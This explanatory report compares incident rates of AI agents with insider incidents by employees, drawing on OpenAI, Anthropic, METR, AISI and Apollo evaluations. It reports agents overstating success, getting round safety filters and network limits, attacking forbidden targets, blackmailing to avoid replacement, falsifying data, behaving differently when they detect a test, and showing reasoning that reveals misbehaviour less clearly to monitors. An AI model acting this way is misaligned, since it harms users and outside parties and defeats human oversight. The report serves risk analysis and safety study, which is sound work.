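To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding assistant, researchers at OpenAI took past tasks that staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. They kept each conversation up to the last step, had a model produce a new final turn, and used another AI system to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the model's behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or uploading credentials to an unapproved service.

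| Flags in 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Level 4, part of a broader harmful plan | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 73 and 34 flags is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since both models received the same tasks. The absolute rates are less certain because a flag is a monitor's judgment, not a confirmed incident. The simulation also replaced only the last turn of each task, and an agent that works alone for a day has more opportunities to go wrong.

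The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. This awareness may have improved its behavior, but Astra still behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed it.

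Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In every case, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

This is lower than OpenAI's 0.063%, but it is a rate per completion, which is usually a single response from the model, and one task can require many. If each task takes 50 completions and each completion has a 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 0.5% of tasks will include one, which is about eight times OpenAI's rate. The two companies also count different behavior, so the figures can't show whose agents are safer.

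OpenAI trained another model for long tasks and tried it out with a limited group of staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed, and that the company paused access to it. OpenAI gives no rate for these failures.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the largest collection of individual cases, with 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. It believes most of the public cases happened in real use. But it selected the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Like CERT's case files, the collection is useful for studying what goes wrong, but not for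 calculating a rate.

The counts so far can be compared side by side:

| Source | Conditions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tests, internet on, cyber filters off | 10 of 122 runs |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests, internet on by mistake, cyber safeguards off | 7 runs found among 481 million transcripts |
| METR and Redwood Research | Hacking tests, reduced safeguards | About 700 of some 1,200 agents |
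| OpenAI | Simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks |
| Anthropic | Monitored internal use, Claude Opus 5 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions |
| METR | Selected cases from tests and real use | 44 incidents, no denominator |

These counts don't include a cost per incident, so we can't use them to calculate an expected annual loss per agent like the one for employees.

### Why test results are not workplace rates

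Testers look for situations in which a model is likely to fail, because they learn little from a test that every model passes. OpenAI deliberately used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in its tests in realistic office software, and Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of those tests. That is more than 50 times the rate of serious flags in the replayed coding tasks. The two measures count different things, but the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference.

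Small changes in the instructions can matter as much. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company would have to know how clearly its staff write instructions before applying either percentage to its own agents.

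Models that detect a test may also behave more carefully because they expect to be graded, or more recklessly because they assume that nothing is real. Anthropic's researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped in a real environment, but Mythos 5 had also called its environment a simulation when it attacked real systems.

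A very low rate in a test isn't proof of safety either. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said he didn't find such drops from a high rate to almost zero encouraging, according to Transformer (2026). OpenAI says it didn't create training exercises to target this test, but acknowledges that the result is limited evidence about other tasks because the test covers only two planted targets.

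The best-known experiments on agents as malicious insiders are now mainly of historical interest. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies. Models from every developer in the study sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when this was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goal. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the percentages do not estimate how often an office agent would blackmail anyone.

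Newer models have behaved better in some sabotage tests, but those tests used different scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't consider such low rates strong evidence, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often expressed awareness of being evaluated.

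### From tasks to years

Rates for agents are usually per task or per run, while the rates for people in the previous section are per year. To convert one to the other, we need the number of tasks an agent performs:

> incidents per agent a year = incidents per task × tasks per agent a year

If an agent causes one incident per 100,000 tasks and performs 50,000 tasks a year, it causes 0.5 incidents a year. That is 250 times the human rate of about two incidents a year per 1,000 employees, a figure that comes from organizations that had a serious incident.

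But the agent also does more work. Suppose an employee completes 5,000 comparable tasks a year. The agent does the work of ten employees, who would together cause 0.02 incidents a year. It therefore causes 25 times as many incidents as people doing the same work, not 250 times. Its rate would match theirs if it fell to one incident per 2.5 million tasks.

At OpenAI's simulated rate, Astra would receive about 31 serious flags a year if it did 50,000 tasks. Most of these wouldn't become incidents in the sense used for employees, because many unauthorized actions do no lasting harm. If one flag in 1,600 led to an incident, the agent would cause as many incidents as the ten employees. If one in 100 did, the agent would cause about 16 times as many as they do. Finding out which rate is closer to the truth would require following up flags from real work to see what damage they did.

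Using the rate from AISI's hacking test as a workplace rate would be a mistake. For an agent doing 50,000 tasks a year, a rate of 10 in 122 would mean unsanctioned actions in about 4,100 of them, which a company could hardly overlook.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Two workforces can have the same average number of incidents but very different worst cases. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident in a year. The company would average two incidents a year.

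Suppose the company instead uses 1,000 copies of one agent. They share a flaw that a certain situation triggers, such as an unusual line in a software update that all of them install. The situation has a 0.2% chance of occurring in any year, and when it does, every copy causes an incident. The expected number of incidents per year is again two (0.2% of 1,000).

| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies with a shared flaw |
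|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with none | 13.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | About 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Incidents in a bad year | 6 or 7 | 1,000 |

The copies would probably look safer for a long time. They have a 98% chance of going ten years without an incident, while the employees would almost certainly have several. A manager who compared only the two groups' records would choose the copies and have no warning of the year with 1,000 incidents.

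Real workforces fall between these extremes. Employees share software, training and bad procedures, which may be why one unit of the UK Ministry of Defence had 49 data breaches in about four years. Copies of an agent work on different tasks and won't all meet the same trigger. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face investigation didn't join the attack, but the 700 that did are far more than independent mistakes would produce.

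Using models from several developers would reduce the risk from a shared flaw, unless the agents can influence one another. In a test that OpenAI designed to provoke such influence, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions from a simulated message board in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

A company can also limit the worst case by stopping every copy after the first incident. If 100 copies a day install the faulty update and somebody notices within a day, there will be about 100 incidents instead of 1,000. If all the copies install it in the same minute, noticing quickly won't help.

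### Speed, logs, deterrence and correction

An agent can do in hours what takes a dishonest employee months. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while the Desjardins thief collected data for more than two years. AISI's staff stopped all the affected runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. A security team that reviews logs once a month might catch a dishonest employee partway through, but would find an agent's actions only after they were over.

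The clearest advantage of agents over employees is that a developer can keep a transcript of nearly everything an agent does. An employer rarely knows what an employee was thinking or did away from the computer. No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

Somebody still has to read the logs of what AI agents do. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The incident from January was not found until August. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

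Automated monitors would help, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the developers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected that incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its own incidents. But one of its monitors that reviews transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning made the environment look simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

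Better logs also distort the comparison with people, since agents may seem riskier partly because developers can see more of what they do. OpenAI's monitor checked all 54,218 tasks for every kind of unwanted behavior, and no source on employees is nearly as complete. An employer that could check every employee this thoroughly would surely record many more cases of convenience misuse.

The risk of losing a job or going to prison can deter an employee from selling customer records, and an agent faces neither. But agents also lack many of the motives in CERT's cases, such as debt or revenge for being fired. The documented agent incidents mostly came from pursuing an assigned task too far, so clear limits may do more good than threats. In OpenAI's office tests, a written policy on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4%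 to 3.0%.

Agents are also easier to correct than employees, since a developer can pause or retrain every copy at once, while an employer can't expect everyone it retrains to change their habits on the same day. After its long-running model failed in internal use, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

But a new model can bring new problems to every copy at once. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that failures in a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models it tested to act against outsiders. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but received more flags for searching for credentials. A company that updates its agents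 can't assume that their previous incident rate still applies.
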